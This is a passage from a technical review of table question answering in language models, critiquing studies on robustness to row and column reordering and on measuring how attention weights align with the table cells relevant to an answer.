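The observed 0.40 is very close to this. Reordering rows gave 0.19, far below the 0.44 that the same calculation predicts for unconnected results. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over six models and the value edits covered only 141 of the 204 questions. Still, either the models answered the edited questions erratically or something went wrong in matching them with the originals.

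Exact match also marks an answer wrong whether the model recalled it or misread the table, though a test of recall should separate the two. A model that answers "Bangkok, Thailand" after the edit has probably recalled the fact, while one that answers "Seville, Spain" has read the wrong row. Reporting how often models give the old answer would measure recall much more directly. The open models in these studies date from April 2024 at the latest, and current models are far more capable, so the percentages are best treated as historical results. The same test can still be used on new models.

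### Reordering rows and columns

Reordering a table keeps every fact in it, so the answer should stay the same unless the question is about the order itself, such as which nation the table lists first. Zhou and colleagues removed such questions, which made up about 10% of WikiTableQuestions.

*RobuT*, an earlier benchmark by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, had already shown that both specialised table models and GPT-3 did worse when people altered a table's headers or contents or reworded the question. Zhou and colleagues borrowed its shuffling of whole rows and columns and added tests that show which positions matter. On questions that require finding a single cell, accuracy fell further the lower they moved the row containing the answer. For some systems, accuracy rose when they moved that row to the top. All the tables fitted within 512 tokens, so the drop was not caused by long tables being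 cut off.

Turning rows into columns lowered scores the most. TAPAS dropped 61.0 percentage points from a starting score of 71.8%, while GPT-3.5 dropped 17.3 points from almost the same starting score. Fine-tuning TAPAS on transposed tables reduced its drop only to 46.8 points. These failures concern how a system finds a cell, and they don't show that it used the wrong cells when it answered correctly from the original layout.

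A position shortcut, by contrast, can produce correct answers for a bad reason. Editors often sort medal tables by gold medals, so a model could answer question B by returning the first name in the table. Zhou and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by moving the relevant rows to random positions and comparing questions that contain words like "highest" or "lowest" with other questions. If a model uses the sorting, its answers should change more on the first kind.

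| System | Variation, comparison questions (%) | Variation, other questions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 11.0 | 4.0 | 6.94 |
| Llama 2 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 4.22 |
| OmniTab | 7.4 | 6.0 | 1.35 |
| TAPEX | 10.2 | 9.7 | 0.54 |
| Binder | 9.5 | 9.1 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 0.22 |

TAPAS has the largest gap. Zhou and colleagues conclude that all six systems use shortcuts because every gap is above zero, but the smallest gaps are too small to support that. Even if all 1,562 questions were comparisons, a gap of 0.22 points would amount to three or four questions. GPT-3.5's answers changed often on both kinds of question, which suggests that it is sensitive to row order in general. Comparison questions may also be harder, and models may give less stable answers to harder questions whether or not they use shortcuts. A more specific test would move Uzbekistan to the top of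 the medal table and check whether the answer to question B changes to "Uzbekistan".

TAPAS had also scored lowest in the deletion test, which Zhou and colleagues took as a sign that it attends most to cell values. The two results are compatible, because a model that always returns the first name in the table would answer question B correctly and fail once someone deletes "China". Deletion shows that the answer depends on the cell, but not that the model compared the gold medals to choose it.

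The studies disagree about whether row order or column order matters more. Zhou and colleagues found that shuffling columns did more harm than shuffling rows, especially to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In the larger models that Bhandari and colleagues tested, moving rows lowered exact match on WikiTableQuestions from 0.36 to 0.30, while moving columns lowered it only to 0.35. Questions about row order could explain some of the difference. If a question asks which nation comes after China in the table, moving the rows changes the correct answer, so a model that reads the new table correctly is marked wrong.

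### Attention spread and lost accuracy

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether reordering changed the attention of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured attention entropy, which is low when an attention head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. They compared the average change in entropy with the loss in exact match for five rearrangements: swapping rows, swapping columns, transposing the table, and transposing it with a row swap or with a column swap.

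Arrangements that changed entropy more also tended to reduce accuracy more. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.90, with a p-value of 0.037. The p-value is meant to give the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two rankings were unrelated. For $n$ items it is possible to work back from the correlation to the rankings:

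$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.90$$

Here $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. A sum of 2 means that the rankings agreed except for one pair of neighbours in the opposite order. Five items have 120 possible orderings, of which 5 give a correlation of 0.90 or more and another 5 give −0.90 or less. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published 0.037 matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for so few items.

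Bhandari and colleagues then repeated the calculation for individual heads and layers and found the strongest correlations mainly in the middle layers. The model has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Because each calculation uses only five points, about 43 heads would reach a correlation of 0.90 by chance even if entropy had nothing to do with accuracy. The pattern also has clear exceptions. One of the heads that the researchers single out as most sensitive is in the first layer, and their example of an insensitive head is in layer 19.

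The correlation was also positive in nearly all of 18 combinations of six smaller models and three datasets, and strongest in instruction-tuned models. This is weaker support than 18 independent results would be, because every combination uses the same five rearrangements. A drastic change such as transposing and then swapping columns could disturb attention and reduce accuracy in every model, even if neither effect causes the other. In the final version, Bhandari and colleagues keep both claims, the correlation and the peak in the middle layers, and call for attention mechanisms designed around table structure.

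Even a reliable correlation would not show which cells the model used. The entropy in this study covers all the tokens in the prompt, including the instructions, whereas Wang and colleagues calculate it within the table alone. With either method, a head's entropy stays the same if all its attention moves from Japan's 10 to China's 9.

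## Turning attention weights into a score for each cell

Researchers need a score for each cell to distinguish attention to Japan's 10 from attention to China's 9, but a model doesn't produce one. When Llama-3.1-8B reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, its 1,024 heads compute about 500 million attention weights. Researchers have to make several decisions to reduce these to nine scores, one for each body cell of the medal table, and some of those decisions can reverse a result.

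Attention weights are awkward to obtain. Developers of closed models don't release them, and the software that runs open models usually computes attention with a fast routine that never stores them. In the TABALIGN study, Kwok and colleagues ran two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts text and images. One copy wrote the answers, and the other used a slower routine to supply the attention weights. The researchers had compressed both copies to about four bits per parameter, but by different methods, so the two could sometimes disagree. In those cases, the weights correspond to the second copy's answer, which the researchers didn't record. It would solve this to have the second copy answer too and drop the questions on which the two differ.

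### The position that attends

Every attention weight runs from one position to another, so the researcher first has to choose which positions' attention to measure. For question A, "How many silver medals did Japan win?", the researcher has three options.

Attention from the question tokens can show how the model matches words, for example whether "Japan" in the question attends to "Japan" in the table. In a left-to-right model, this works only if the table comes before the question.

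Kwok and colleagues read the attention weights at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the reply is just "10", the model predicts the answer at this position.

The third option is to average the weights over the tokens the model generates, as Wang and colleagues did. Their prompts asked for answers in JSON, a format for structured data, so when they asked question B, "Which nation won the most gold medals?", Qwen2.5-7B put the word "China" inside a code block with brackets, quotation marks and a field name. Suppose such a reply has 15 tokens, and the China cell gets a weight of 0.30 at the position where the model chooses "China" and 0.01 at each of the other 14. The average is 0.029, which mostly reflects how the model writes the formatting around the answer.

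Another easy mistake is to read the attention at the answer token itself. A model chooses each token at the position before it, so the attention that selects "China" is at the quotation mark before the word. An average over all generated tokens includes that quotation mark, but if the reply were just "10", the average would miss the relevant position because it is in the prompt.

One of Wang and colleagues' results reversed depending on which token positions they included. When they counted only the final answer tokens, written reasoning slightly lowered attention to the table in the middle and late layers. When they averaged over everything the model wrote, reasoning raised attention to the table in those layers. Only the first few layers showed an increase under both measures.

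### Layers and heads

In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, attention to the table is highest in the first layers, falls, and rises to a second peak around layers 10 to 15. Attention within the table is also most concentrated in the middle layers and spreads out later. Kwok and colleagues average attention over the last four layers, so in these two models their method would measure it after it had spread out. They used a different model, which may peak elsewhere, but scores from the last four layers are not comparable with scores from layers 10 to 15.

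Layer numbers don't transfer between models either. Layers 10 to 15 are between a third and half of the way through Llama's 32 layers, but in the first quarter of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64. Wang and colleagues found that the second peak is deeper in larger models.

Attention can change greatly from one layer to the next. Kwok and colleagues measured where the last prompt token of Qwen3-VL-8B attends in each layer, using 30 prompts that showed the table as an image. In layers 0 to 6, the question received 38% to 52% of the attention. From layer 7 onwards, 70% to 91% went to the system text and chat-format markers.

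In the same test, the tokens representing the picture received exactly zero attention in all 36 layers. Kwok and colleagues took this as a property of the model and decided to score only text tokens. But an exact zero is suspicious, because softmax gives every position a positive weight unless a mask blocks it, and rounding is unlikely to erase hundreds of weights in every head of every layer. The researchers checked that the prompt contained the picture, that the weights summed to 1, and that the question received a sensible share of the attention. All three checks would also pass if the software had mistakenly masked the picture from that position.

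Averaging over heads, as most researchers do, raises a similar problem. Suppose one of a layer's 32 heads gives the 10 a weight of 0.80 and the other 31 give it 0.01. The average is 0.035. A cell that gets 0.05 from every head would rank higher, although no head singles it out. One alternative is to use only heads that earlier work has linked to copying text from the prompt. Wang and colleagues looked at 32 such "retrieval heads" and found that they were largely the same heads through which the table contributed most. In Llama-3.1-8B they cluster in layers 14–15 and 26–28, so using only the middle layers or only the last four would miss some of them.

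Entropy depends on whether we pool the heads before or after computing it. If one head puts all its attention on "Japan" and another puts all its attention on the 10, each has an entropy of zero. Pooling the two heads first gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues pool first, so low entropy in their results means that a layer's heads concentrate on the same tokens. A layer with high entropy could still consist of sharply focused heads that attend to different cells.

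### Rescaling

Once the model has begun its reply, each new token also attends to the text generated so far. To compare short and long replies, Wang and colleagues divide each weight by the token's total attention to the input. Suppose a token gives 0.20 of its attention to the table, 0.40 to the rest of the input and 0.40 to earlier parts of the reply. The table's rescaled share is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33.

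Now suppose that a token at the end of a long chain of reasoning gives 0.04 to the table, 0.08 to the rest of the input and 0.88 to the reasoning. Its rescaled share is also 0.33, although it gives the table only a fifth as much attention. If Wang and colleagues used the same rescaled formula for their recount on final answer tokens, the shift from table to reasoning that they offer as an explanation would cancel out. The small drop would mean only that attention to the table fell relative to attention to the question and the system prompt, and the actual fall in attention to the table could be much larger.

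### From tokens to cells

The next step is to decide which tokens belong to which cell. The safest way is to record where each cell starts and ends while writing out the table, then match those positions to the tokens. Searching for the cell's text can match the wrong cell. A search for Uzbekistan's "1" would find the first digit of China's "13", and in the full medal table Japan has a 7 under both gold and bronze.

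Cells also differ in length. Kwok and colleagues add up the weights of all the tokens in a cell, which favours cells with many tokens. If "Uzbekistan" takes four tokens with a weight of 0.02 each, it scores 0.08 and ranks above a one-token "10" with a weight of 0.07. With the mean, "Uzbekistan" scores 0.02 and ranks below "10". But the mean penalises a long cell when the model attends to just one of its tokens, as it may if the first token of a name already carries enough information. The sum is the natural choice for measuring shares, because the cell scores then add up to the table's total. For ranking cells, it is worth checking whether the result holds with both.

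Llama 3 models keep a number of up to three digits in one token, while Qwen models use one token per digit, so the 10 is one token for Llama and two for Qwen.

Headers and delimiters (the vertical bars, line breaks and HTML tags) are part of the table but hold no values. Kwok and colleagues add the attention weight on a header to its column. Leaving out delimiters gives a cleaner score but may remove attention that the model uses to find a cell, since Zhang and colleagues found that models locate columns by counting bars.

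Wang and colleagues compute entropy over all the table's tokens, including delimiters. They report much higher entropy for HTML tables than for Markdown ones and suggest that the extra tags make it harder for the model to concentrate on particular cells. The formula alone could produce part of this difference. If half of each cell's attention moved from its text to a tag beside it, the entropy would rise by ln 2, or 0.69, even though the cell's total attention stayed the same. Computing entropy over cells would show whether attention is really less concentrated with HTML. Accuracy gives little evidence that it is, since Qwen2.5-7B got 62.15% of questions right with Markdown and 61.35% with HTML.

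### Six measures on one example

The weights below are invented. They represent attention from the last prompt token to each body cell under question A, averaged over the heads of one layer and summed over the tokens in each cell.

| Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| China: 0.03 | 13: 0.02 | 9: 0.09 |
| **Japan: 0.10** | 7: 0.04 | **10: 0.07** |
| Uzbekistan: 0.02 | 1: 0.01 | 2: 0.02 |

The nine cells receive 0.40 in total. Suppose the three headers get 0.09 of the remaining 0.60, the delimiters 0.06, the question 0.15 and the instructions 0.30. The relevant cells, in bold, are "Japan" and "10", leaving out the headers for now.

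**Attention share.** This measures how much attention a whole segment of the input receives, such as the table or the question. In layer $l$, the share of segment $S$ is

$$D^{l}(S)=\frac{1}{|G|\,N}\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{j\in S}\alpha^{l,h}_{i,j}}{\sum_{k\in I}\alpha^{l,h}_{i,k}}$$

Here $G$ is the set of positions whose attention the researcher measures, $N$ is the number of heads, and $I$ is the whole input. In the example, the table's share is 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.55. A share is hard to interpret without the segment's length. The system prompt that Wang and colleagues used is a single short sentence plus formatting markers, but it acts as an attention sink and gets more attention than the table in most layers.

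**Table attention entropy.** This measures how widely attention spreads within the table $T$:

$$E^{l}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\Big(-\sum_{j\in T}P_i(j)\ln P_i(j)\Big),\qquad P_i(j)=\frac{\sum_h\alpha^{l,h}_{i,j}}{\sum_{k\in T}\sum_h\alpha^{l,h}_{i,k}}$$

Wang and colleagues let $j$ run over tokens. If $j$ runs over the nine cells instead, each weight is divided by 0.40 and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.95 nats. The maximum is ln 9, or 2.20 nats. Since $e^{1.95}$ is about 7, the attention is about as spread out as if it were split equally among seven cells.

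**Overlap score.** Kwok and colleagues use the share of the table's attention that falls on the relevant cells:

$$R=\frac{\sum_c a_c\,m_c}{\sum_c a_c}$$

Here $a_c$ is the attention on cell $c$, and $m_c$ is 1 if the cell is relevant and 0 otherwise. The example gives 0.17/0.40 = 0.425, compared with 2/9 = 0.222 if all cells received the same attention. The score does not depend on how much attention the table gets overall. It would still be 0.425 if every weight were a hundred times smaller, so it is best to report the table's share of total attention beside it.

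**Top-k hit rate.** This is the share of questions for which the answer cell is among the $k$ cells with the most attention:

$$\text{Hit}_k=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}\big[c^*_q\in \text{Top}_k(a_q)\big]$$

There are $Q$ questions, $c^*_q$ is the answer cell for question $q$, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true. In the example, the answer cell, 10, ranks third, so the question is a miss for $k=1$ and $k=2$ and a hit from $k=3$. If any relevant cell counted, "Japan" would make it a hit at $k=1$. The measure also depends on table size. Picking 20 cells at random finds the answer 20% of the time in a table of 100 cells and always in a table of 20. If a hit in any of six layers were enough, six independent random picks of 20 cells would succeed 74% of the time in the larger table.

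**AUROC.** This compares every relevant cell with every irrelevant one:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|R|\,|U|}\sum_{r\in R}\sum_{u\in U}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_r>a_u]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_r=a_u]\Big)$$

In this formula, $R$ is the set of relevant cells and $U$ is the set of irrelevant ones. The "Japan" cell scores higher than all seven irrelevant cells. The "10" cell scores higher than six of them but lower than China's "9". The relevant cell therefore scores higher in 13 of the 14 pairs, which gives 0.93.

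Despite a high AUROC of 0.93, the model gives more attention to China's silver medals than to the number needed for the answer. At the same AUROC, more irrelevant cells outrank each relevant cell in a larger table. In a table of 87 cells with three relevant ones, an AUROC of 0.93 means that about six irrelevant cells outrank each relevant cell on average. The score also depends on which cells are labeled relevant. If only the cell containing 10 counts as relevant, the same weights give an AUROC of 0.75.

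**Mean squared error.** This treats the human labels as target values, so lower is better:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-m_c)^2$$

$C$ is the number of cells. The error depends on how the researcher scales the attention weights. In the example, it is 0.187 with the raw weights, 0.146 if they are rescaled to sum to 1, and 0.142 if they are rescaled so that the largest is 1. When the weights sum to 1, even perfect attention has an error above zero, because two relevant cells can't both have a weight of 1. If each has a weight of 0.5, the error is 0.056.

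*TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare a table given as a picture with the same table given as text. For the question "How many plants are in Algeria?", attention was closer to the human labels with the picture. The pilot study used Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model whose attention to picture tokens was exactly zero in the TABALIGN study. The two results are compatible only if the studies took the weights from different positions or extracted them differently, which is a good reason to state the positions and the extraction method alongside any attention map.

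Headers can now go back in. Suppose their 0.09 consists of 0.01 for "Nation", 0.02 for "Gold" and 0.06 for "Silver".

| Treatment of headers | Overlap score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.425 | 0.93 |
| Count them as cells, with "Silver" relevant | 0.469 | 0.93 |
| Count them as cells, with none relevant | 0.347 | 0.95 |
| Divide each header's weight among the cells below it | 0.395 | 0.86 |

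Labeling all the headers irrelevant lowers the overlap score but raises AUROC, because it adds six comparisons (two relevant cells against three headers) and the relevant cell scores higher in all of them. Dividing each header's weight among the cells below it instead raises the score of China's 9 above that of "Japan", because the "Silver" header adds as much to the 9 as to the 10.

### The same weights on different cells

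Suppose each row's weights move up one row, and China's weights move to the bottom row. "China" now gets 0.10 and its 9 gets 0.07, as if the question were about China, while "Japan" and the 10 get 0.02 each.

| Measure | Original weights | Weights moved up a row | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| Overlap score | 0.425 | 0.100 | 0.222 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
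| MSE, weights summing to 1 | 0.146 | 0.219 | 0.185 |

Entropy stays the same because it depends only on the sizes of the weights. The other three measures become worse than under uniform attention. A fall in entropy in the middle layers therefore shows that attention has narrowed, but checking whether it has narrowed to the right cells requires comparing it with labels.

### Controls

A score needs a baseline, and the simplest is uniform attention, either across cells or across tokens. Equal attention to every cell gives an overlap of 2/9, or 0.222. Equal attention to every token gives a lower overlap when irrelevant cells are long. If "Uzbekistan" has four tokens and every other cell has one, the relevant cells contain two of the 12 tokens, and the baseline is 0.167. The token baseline is fairer when the cell scores are sums over tokens.

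Shuffling the relevance labels shows how often a score as high as the observed one would arise by chance. Of the 36 ways to choose two cells out of nine, two have an overlap of at least 0.425 with the example weights. A random pair would therefore do as well about 6% of the time, so a single question is weak evidence. Kwok and colleagues ran this kind of test on 20 questions, keeping the attention fixed and shuffling the labels 50 times per question. Averaged over many shuffles, the overlap equals the share of cells that are relevant, which is also the score for uniform attention.

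Stricter shuffles keep part of the table's structure. In the example, shuffling the labels within each row gives an average overlap of 0.35, and shuffling within each column gives 0.275. Most of the advantage over 0.222 therefore comes from attending to Japan's row rather than from picking the right cells inside it.

The choice of shuffle mattered in the TABALIGN study. Kwok and colleagues describe the shuffle over the whole table as the most demanding and used it for their significance test. For ModernBERT, a small bidirectional text encoder, the overlap with the human labels was 0.100. It fell to 0.079 after the whole-table shuffle but only to 0.099 after a shuffle within rows. Assuming the within-row shuffle kept each label in its own row, ModernBERT's attention favoured the right rows but hardly distinguished between the cells in them.

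None of these shuffles removes the attention that a cell gets regardless of the question. A model might favour the last column, for example, or cells near the end of the prompt. To measure this, researchers can keep the table and ask something unrelated, such as how many letters the word "medal" has. Suppose China's 9 still gets 0.08, while Japan's 10 gets only 0.02. Question A then adds 0.01 to the 9 and 0.05 to the 10, so most of the attention on the 9 doesn't depend on the question. The comparison is cleanest when the table comes before the question, because the table's vectors then stay the same. A stricter test is to ask how many silver medals China won. The relevant cells are then "China" and "9", so the attention should move to them.

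Changing the row order directly tests for position effects. Kwok and colleagues scored each table in its original order and in four random orders, moving the labels with the rows, and calculated the standard deviation of the five AUROCs. The median standard deviation for Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.12, so a single row order doesn't give a reliable AUROC for an individual question.

The last control concerns the choice of layer. Random attention has a 2 in 36 chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.93 on the example. If the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B were independent, the chance that at least one of them reached it would be

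$$1-\left(\frac{34}{36}\right)^{32}\approx 0.84$$

Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, and averaging over many questions lowers it further. But a researcher who tries every layer and reports only the best will still overstate the result, and the problem is worse with 1,024 heads to choose from. Researchers can avoid this by reporting every layer, or by choosing the layer on one set of questions and scoring it on another. For their top-20 test, Wang and colleagues instead used layers 10 to 15 because entropy was low there. Entropy doesn't depend on which cells are relevant, so this choice doesn't directly favour layers that happen to match the labels.

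## How closely attention matches the relevant cells

Once researchers have an attention score for each cell and a list of the relevant cells, they can check how well the two agree. In the models covered by three 2026 studies, relevant cells receive only modestly more attention than chance would predict. In a large table, dozens of irrelevant cells can still receive more attention than a relevant one.

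All of these models are open, because the test requires access to their attention weights. Wang and colleagues studied 16 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The other two studies used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Nobody has published comparable results for the most capable current models, which are larger and mostly closed.

### Attention narrows in the middle layers

Wang and colleagues gave each model 2,000 questions and statements, 500 from each of WikiTableQuestions, HiTab, AIT-QA and TabFact. Eight of the models were general-purpose, five had extra training on tables, and three were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks.

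Averaged over the samples, table attention entropy follows a rough U-shape across the layers and is lowest in the middle ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as three phases, in which the model scans the whole table, picks out the relevant cells, and then uses them to write the answer. In larger models, entropy stays low for more layers. In the mixture-of-experts models, attention first covers part of the table, then spreads over all of it, and then narrows. The paper's appendix nonetheless describes all 16 models as following the same pattern.

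Wang and colleagues use question B, "Which nation won the most gold medals?", as their worked example. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention over the whole table in layer 0, but by layer 14 it was concentrating on the "China" cell and the "Gold" header. Both are relevant under the widest labelling rule. The gold numbers that the model has to compare are also relevant, but Wang and colleagues don't describe them as standing out. The model may have compared them in an earlier layer or at another token position, or not at all. China is in the first row of the full table and has a 1 in the "Rank" column, so a model could reach the same cell without comparing any medals.

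Low entropy does not mean that a model will answer correctly. Llama-3.2-1B answered 6.0% of the WikiTableQuestions sample and 5.4% of the TabFact sample correctly. Guessing on TabFact would score about 50%, so the model must usually have failed to give a valid answer. Its attention still followed the same broad pattern as that of Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 64.6% and 85.8%.

### Does a miss predict a wrong answer?

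Wang and colleagues' main evidence linking attention to correct answers, apart from an experiment that blocks attention to the table, is a test on 200 lookup questions. They checked whether the 20 most attended cells in layers 10 to 15 included the correct cell (a hit) or not (a miss). After a hit, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. Misses accounted for 52.8% of Llama's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen's. They conclude that a miss often predicts an error, and suggest using attention to detect wrong answers.

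Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common misses are. Suppose attention missed the correct cell on 52.8% of all questions. Then 52.8% of Llama's errors would involve a miss even if attention had nothing to do with errors. The useful comparison is between accuracy after a hit and accuracy after a miss, but Wang and colleagues don't report the second figure.

It is possible to work out what the second figure would be for any given share of hits, $h$. Llama answers wrongly after 34.4% of hits, so hits with wrong answers make up $0.344h$ of all questions. They are also 47.2% of all errors, since the other 52.8% involve a miss. The overall error rate must then be $0.344h/0.472 = 0.729h$, which gives

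$$\text{accuracy after a miss} = 1-\frac{0.528\times 0.729\,h}{1-h} = 1-0.385\,\frac{h}{1-h}$$

This equals 65.6%, the accuracy after a hit, when $h$ is 47.2%. Hits are associated with better answers only if they are more common than that. For Qwen, the same calculation gives a threshold of 25.6%.

| Share of questions with a hit | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy after a miss | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy after a miss |
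|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 64% |
| 40% | 74% | 44% |
| 50% | 62% | 16% |
| 60% | 42% | impossible |
| 70% | 10% | impossible |

The impossible entries would require more wrong answers after a miss than there were misses. Qwen's share of hits can therefore be at most 54%, and Llama's at most 72%.

Wang and colleagues report that the attended cells matched the model's final response in 53.0% of cases for Llama and 43.9% for Qwen. These figures don't give $h$, because the response may be wrong. For example, if a model attends to Japan's 7 and answers 7, the attended cell matches the response even though it is the wrong cell.

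The percentages should come from whole numbers of questions, which narrows the possibilities further. With 200 questions or fewer, only one set of counts produces both of Llama's figures after rounding. Llama must have had 122 hits, 80 of them with correct answers, and 89 errors, 47 of them with a miss. If all 200 questions counted, Llama had 78 misses and answered 31 of those questions correctly, or 40%. Qwen's figures fit three sets of counts, which would put its accuracy after a miss at 52%, 44% or 9%. Both models would then do clearly worse after a miss than after a hit.

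This reconstruction assumes that Wang and colleagues counted each question once. That may be wrong, since no whole number out of 200 gives 43.9% (87 is 43.5% and 88 is 44.0%). If they dropped a few questions, the conclusion still holds, and accuracy after a miss would be even lower. But if they counted each of the six layers separately, many other combinations would fit. An association is likely, but the missing figure is needed to be sure.

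Even a real association between hits and correct answers could come from table size. A random list of 20 cells would include the correct one 42% of the time in the full medal table, which has 48 cells including headers, but less often in a larger table. Small tables are also easier to answer questions about. In Kwok and colleagues' TABALIGN study, a version of the system built from Qwen3-VL-8B alone answered 81.6% of questions correctly on the smallest WikiTableQuestions tables (27 to 60 cells) and 68.9% on the largest (173 cells or more). Small tables would therefore produce more hits and more correct answers even if attention had no effect on accuracy. Comparing hits and misses among tables of similar size would remove this problem.

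If Wang and colleagues averaged over the generated tokens here too, their averages include the moment when the model copied its answer from the table. A model about to write 7 will probably attend to a cell that contains 7. Attention could then miss the relevant cells because the model had already chosen the wrong answer, and the miss would be of little use as an early warning.

### Scoring attention against labelled cells

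In the broader TABALIGN pilot study, Kwok and colleagues compared attention with their full set of 1,600 labelled tables and scored every cell. They tested five models, all given the tables as text. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B use left-to-right attention, while ModernBERT, which has only 149 million parameters, uses bidirectional attention.

The other two, LLaDA-8B and DiffuLLaMA-7B, are diffusion language models, which start with a block of blank positions and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Their attention is bidirectional. LLaDA was trained as a diffusion model from the start, while DiffuLLaMA was converted from Llama 2, an ordinary left-to-right model, through further training.

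The table below combines three of the study's measurements. The AUROC column covers all eight datasets, and the next column shows how much AUROC varies when a table's rows are reordered. The last two columns give the overlap score on 20 WikiTableQuestions examples, first with the human labels and then with those labels shuffled over the whole table.

| Model | Attention | AUROC | Median standard deviation over row orders | Overlap, human labels | Overlap, shuffled labels |
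|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | bidirectional | 0.569 | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-8B | left-to-right | 0.623 | 0.138 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | left-to-right | 0.628 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | bidirectional | 0.639 | 0.123 | 0.246 | 0.079 |
| LLaDA-8B | bidirectional | 0.677 | 0.074 | 0.152 | 0.082 |

All five AUROCs are above 0.5, but none is high. In a table of 87 cells with three relevant ones, an AUROC of 0.628 means that, on average, about 31 irrelevant cells get more attention than each relevant cell. For LLaDA, the number is about 27. Someone who highlighted the most attended cells as the model's evidence would mostly highlight irrelevant cells.

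Kwok and colleagues' choice of the last four layers may explain part of this. Scoring every layer would show whether Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B match the labels better in earlier layers.

The overlap scores show a similar pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B gave 11.9% of its table attention to the relevant cells, compared with 7.9% when the labels were shuffled. Kwok and colleagues checked the difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences on individual questions by size and tests whether they tend to go in one direction. The p-value was 0.0000095, close to the lowest possible with 20 questions (0.0000019). Qwen3-VL-8B therefore scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones on almost every question, but by a small margin. LLaDA had a larger average margin but a higher p-value, 0.00048, so its advantage varied more from question to question. Because the shuffled labels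 mark just as many cells, the result supports the researchers' claim that the score measures more than how concentrated attention is.

The best model depends on the measure. DiffuLLaMA has by far the highest overlap, at 0.246, but its AUROC on WikiTableQuestions as a whole is 0.635, below Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.644 and LLaDA's 0.673. The overlap score comes from only 20 questions, which may not be typical, but the two measures can also differ on the same questions. If a model gives one relevant cell a very large weight and ranks the other relevant cells near the bottom, its overlap will be high and its AUROC mediocre.

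### Changing the order of the rows

For the reordering test, Kwok and colleagues took 50 questions from each dataset and scored each table in five row orders. They dropped questions with too few usable orders, for example because the table exceeded a limit of 2,048 tokens. That left 319 of the 400 questions. Because of the token limit, the results probably underrepresent long tables.

The best and worst orders of the same table differed in AUROC by an average of 0.31 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.21 for LLaDA. Both differences are several times larger than the 0.049 gap between the two models' overall scores.

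LLaDA's median standard deviation was 40% lower than that of Qwen3-VL-8B, and ModernBERT's was 63% lower. Kwok and colleagues count stability in a model's favour, but a model that gave every cell equal attention would score an AUROC of 0.5 in every order, with a standard deviation of zero. ModernBERT's AUROC of 0.569 isn't far from that, so its stability may mostly show that its attention depends little on which cells are relevant. LLaDA's stability is more meaningful because its attention also matches the labels better than Qwen3-VL-8B's does.

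Small tables also make AUROC less stable. In a table of four cells with one relevant cell, AUROC can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 unless cells tie, so a small change in the weights can move it by a third. This may be why Qwen3-VL-8B had its highest average standard deviation, 0.221, on the small tables of TabMWP, compared with 0.091 on TabFact.

### Is bidirectional attention the cause?

Kwok and colleagues conclude that bidirectional attention matches human labels better than left-to-right attention does. LLaDA's lead over Qwen3-VL-8B is probably not a fluke of the sample. They don't report a test of it, since the significance tests in their reordering experiment compare variability, not AUROC itself. But a rough bound is easy to find. The difference between two AUROCs on one question lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 1. Over 1,600 questions, the standard error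 is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1600}} = 0.025$$

The lead of 0.049 is about twice this worst case, and the true standard error is probably much smaller. DiffuLLaMA's lead of 0.011 over Qwen3-VL-8B is too small to be conclusive. DiffuLLaMA scored lower on four of the eight datasets, and its average is higher mainly because of MMQA and InfoTabs. The paper's main text says that DiffuLLaMA did better than Qwen3-VL-8B, but its appendix says that it did worse.

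The difference between LLaDA and Qwen3-VL-8B may not come from the direction of attention. The two models also had different developers, training text and training methods, any of which could affect which cells a model attends to. Kwok and colleagues rule out training on images as an explanation by showing that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B score almost the same, but they don't rule out the others. The two left-to-right models also belong to the same family, so the study can't show how much left-to-right models differ from one another.

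The most informative comparison available would be between DiffuLLaMA and the Llama 2 model it came from, because they share most of their training, but Kwok and colleagues didn't score Llama 2's attention. The two models also differ in the amount of training as well as the direction of attention. A clean test would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same text, that differ only in the direction of attention.

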